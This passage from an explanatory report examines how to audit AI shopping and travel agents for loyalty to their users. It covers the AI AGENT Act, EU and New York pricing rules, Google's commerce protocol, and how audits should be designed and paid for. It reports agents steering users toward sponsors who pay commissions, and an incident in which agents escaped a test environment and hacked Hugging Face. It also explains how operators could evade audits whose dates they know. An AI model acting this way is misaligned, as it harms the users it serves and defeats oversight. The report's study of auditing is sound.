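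A sandbox test might not have revealed steering anyway. Days before the launch, an agent in the same sandbox bought nine pizzas from Papa John's under an agreement with Lloyds Bank that capped its spending per transaction and per month. The purchase is good evidence that a bank can keep an agent within a budget (part of claim 6), but it doesn't show why the agent chose one pizza over another.

The public otherwise relies on Meta's own account. According to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, Meta says that Muse can't buy anything without approval, that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers, and that a separate "security agent" checks Muse's actions against the user's permissions. The security agent is an internal control, so it isn't independent evidence for users.

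### An American bill on agents' loyalty

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a draft law that US Senator Mark Warner released in June, would require AI agents to be loyal to their users. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records of its actions, and show them to the user on request. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

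Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, with no other sponsor listed, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it, so Ana can't rely on these duties yet. The firm says the introduced version keeps the main duties.

Like other logs, these records would help Ana with claim 6 and part of claim 2. But the draft requires records only of actions, so a firm could arguably comply without recording its system prompt, its commissions or the flights the agent rejected. Ana would see that the agent had booked the $612 flight, but she might not learn why the agent chose it.

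The draft's wording leaves other gaps. It bans conduct that benefits the agent, but it defines the agent as software, and commissions go to the firm behind it. The ban on foreseeable harm might still cover conduct that benefits the firm. The duties also apply only to agents that act on platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so they might not cover a booking on a small airline's own website.

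The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the law and could recognise private bodies to certify agents. Ana would know from a certificate that somebody had examined the agent, but if she then complained of steering, the FTC would initially presume that the agent had complied. The draft also lets firms register based on their own statements and allows up to 180 days before anyone evaluates the registration, so an agent might serve customers for months without an outside check.

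Under one provision, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. This suits small, widespread frauds, because overcharging a million customers by $2.20 each would count as a million violations, even though none of them would have much reason to sue.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) calls assistants that work for a platform at the user's expense "double agents" and warns that verifying an agent's faithfulness is a very hard technical problem. Warner's bill would make disloyalty illegal, but someone would still have to detect it.

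### Paid rankings and personal prices

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements and payments made specifically for a higher ranking. According to the 2019 law that added this ban, a higher commission can count as such a payment, while an ordinary listing fee normally doesn't. If an airline paid a 5% commission instead of 2% to appear first, the trader showing the results would therefore have to disclose the payment.

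The ban applies to an agent that shows Ana a ranked list. It applies less clearly if the agent searches on its own and books one flight, since she never sees search results. A court would have to decide whether a single recommendation counts as a search result.

The EU's AI Act adds little here. It requires firms to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't reveal who is paying the firm. It also bans deceptive or manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but Ana's $72 loss probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

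New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, is relevant to claim 5, that other buyers weren't offered a lower price. A seller that uses a customer's personal data to set her price by algorithm must generally display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." She can learn from the notice that the price is personal, but not whether it is higher than other people's. A seller that varies its prices at random, as Instacart may have done, doesn't have to show the notice.

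When an agent does the shopping, it may be the only one to read a pricing notice. Ana should therefore tell her agent to report any notice it finds, and check the page herself before she approves the purchase.

| Rule or scheme | Status | Claims it helps to check | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance | Explains binding law | Part of 4 | Customers, and the CMA if it investigates |
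| Privacy regulator's scheme for Muse | Voluntary | None directly | The regulator |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill in committee | 6, part of 2 and 4 | The user, on request |
| EU ban on hidden paid ranking | In force | Part of 4 | Customers |
| New York pricing act | In force | Part of 5 | Shoppers or their agents |

None of these rules requires a provider to produce evidence that its token count is right (claim 1) or that it ran the promised model (claim 3). Lying about either would probably break ordinary consumer law, but a customer would first have to discover the lie.

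### Reading incentives from public documents

Outsiders can also check firms' published technical documents for signs of what the firms want their agents to do. In January 2026, Google released the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents buy from shops. Lindsay Owens, who heads Groundwork Collaborative, warned that Google's plans included personalised "upselling", which she took to mean using people's chats to overcharge them. She also objected to a line in the documentation about hiding the complexity of permissions from users on the consent screen.

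Google rejected this reading. It said that upselling means showing customers premium options, which is standard retail practice, and that Google bars merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own websites. Google said the line about consent meant combining related permissions so that users wouldn't have to approve each one.

The documents support part of each account. They show that Google planned for upselling, which gives Owens a reason to ask who benefits from it. They don't show that anyone would pay more for the same product. Google's price rule addresses only part of claim 5, because a merchant could charge Ana a higher personal price on both sites. An agent that steers her from a $40 kettle to a $70 one may not break any pricing rule. To settle the dispute, someone would have to send the same request from accounts with different chat histories and compare the products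 and prices.

Developers disclose much less about how they have tested their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers published in February 2026, records 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. The index describes agents as of late 2025, so it predates Muse.

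### Tests for danger and tests for loyalty

A developer could publish all of its safety tests without having tested whether the agent serves its user. Warner's two bills reflect this distinction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, he presented the AI AGENT Act alongside the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to test advanced models before release. He cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

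An auditor testing a model for dangers such as hacking wants to know the worst it can do, and a single confirmed case may be enough to delay its release. An auditor checking whether an agent favours sponsors over users usually has to compare rates, such as how often it books an airline when that airline pays a commission and when it doesn't. Those rates depend on the operator's prompt, contracts and booking sites, so the auditor has to test the finished service while customers are using it. A model that passes every hacking test could still run a thousand shopping agents, some of them with instructions to favour sponsors.

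### What an auditor needs

The auditor of Ana's travel firm needs the firm's system prompt, logs and commission contracts, and a way to rerun bookings with one line changed. The auditor also needs ordinary customer accounts that the firm can't recognise, to check whether customers get the system the firm showed her. Even then, she can't settle claims 1 and 3 without access to the model's provider, or claim 5 without other customers' quotes.

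The auditor also has to be independent of the firm. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large platforms and search engines to have annual outside audits. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. She can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and she can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give her access to the relevant data and premises. This requirement wouldn't cover Ana's small travel firm, which would be far below the law's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

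Tests should be repeated and unannounced. Suppose an operator turns steering on for half the days in a year, and a test always detects it. One test on a random day has a 50% chance of catching the operator, and four such tests have a 94% chance. If the operator knows the dates, it can switch the steering off on those days and pass all four.

Each new version of an agent also needs a new test. British regulators expect firms to reassess an agent when they change it, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). An update that gives an agent new powers or reduces human oversight can change which legal rules apply. Even a routine model update could affect an agent's loyalty to the user, as with the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias.

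Finally, the expected fine for steering users has to exceed what the operator gains from it. Suppose steering earns an operator $10 million a year, and the audits have a 25% chance of exposing it. The fine must then exceed $40 million to make steering unprofitable on average. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its turnover, so it could impose such a fine only on a firm with a turnover above $400 million.

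Auditors also need a reason to be careful. If a firm pays an auditor $400,000 a year and she faces no penalty for failing to notice that it steers users, she has more to lose by reporting the steering than by overlooking it. In Warner's draft, the part on certification bodies gives their certificates legal weight but specifies no liability for a wrong one.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

Small firms may not be able to afford this. Suppose the auditor repeats the earlier test of 59 bookings with a commission and 59 without, on 20 routes every month. At $354 a test, a year of testing costs about $85,000. If the auditor's staff cost another $400,000, the audit comes to 49 cents per booking for a firm with a million bookings a year, but $97 per booking for a firm with 5,000. A regulator could instead audit one small firm in 20 each year, chosen at random, and spread the cost over all of them.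 The cost would fall to about $5 per booking, and any small firm could still be audited.

Firms also object that an audit exposes trade secrets. The auditor can work under a duty of confidentiality, on the firm's premises if necessary, and publish only what customers need. It would help Ana a good deal to know whether every airline pays the same rate, and the firm could tell her that without disclosing that one pays 5% and another 2%.

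Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes like the faulty test code in Maier and colleagues' first attempt, so a second auditor should be able to check the code and the raw records.

The most serious objection is that auditors come to serve the firms that pay them. Warner's draft would exclude any certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. But a body that got all of its revenue from three firms it certified, a third from each, would still qualify.

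Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate, according to an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

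The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than steering, because fares change by the minute and judges can disagree about how to classify an agent's replies. To copy the repeat measurements, a regulator would have to make auditors save every page the agent saw and every answer it gave.
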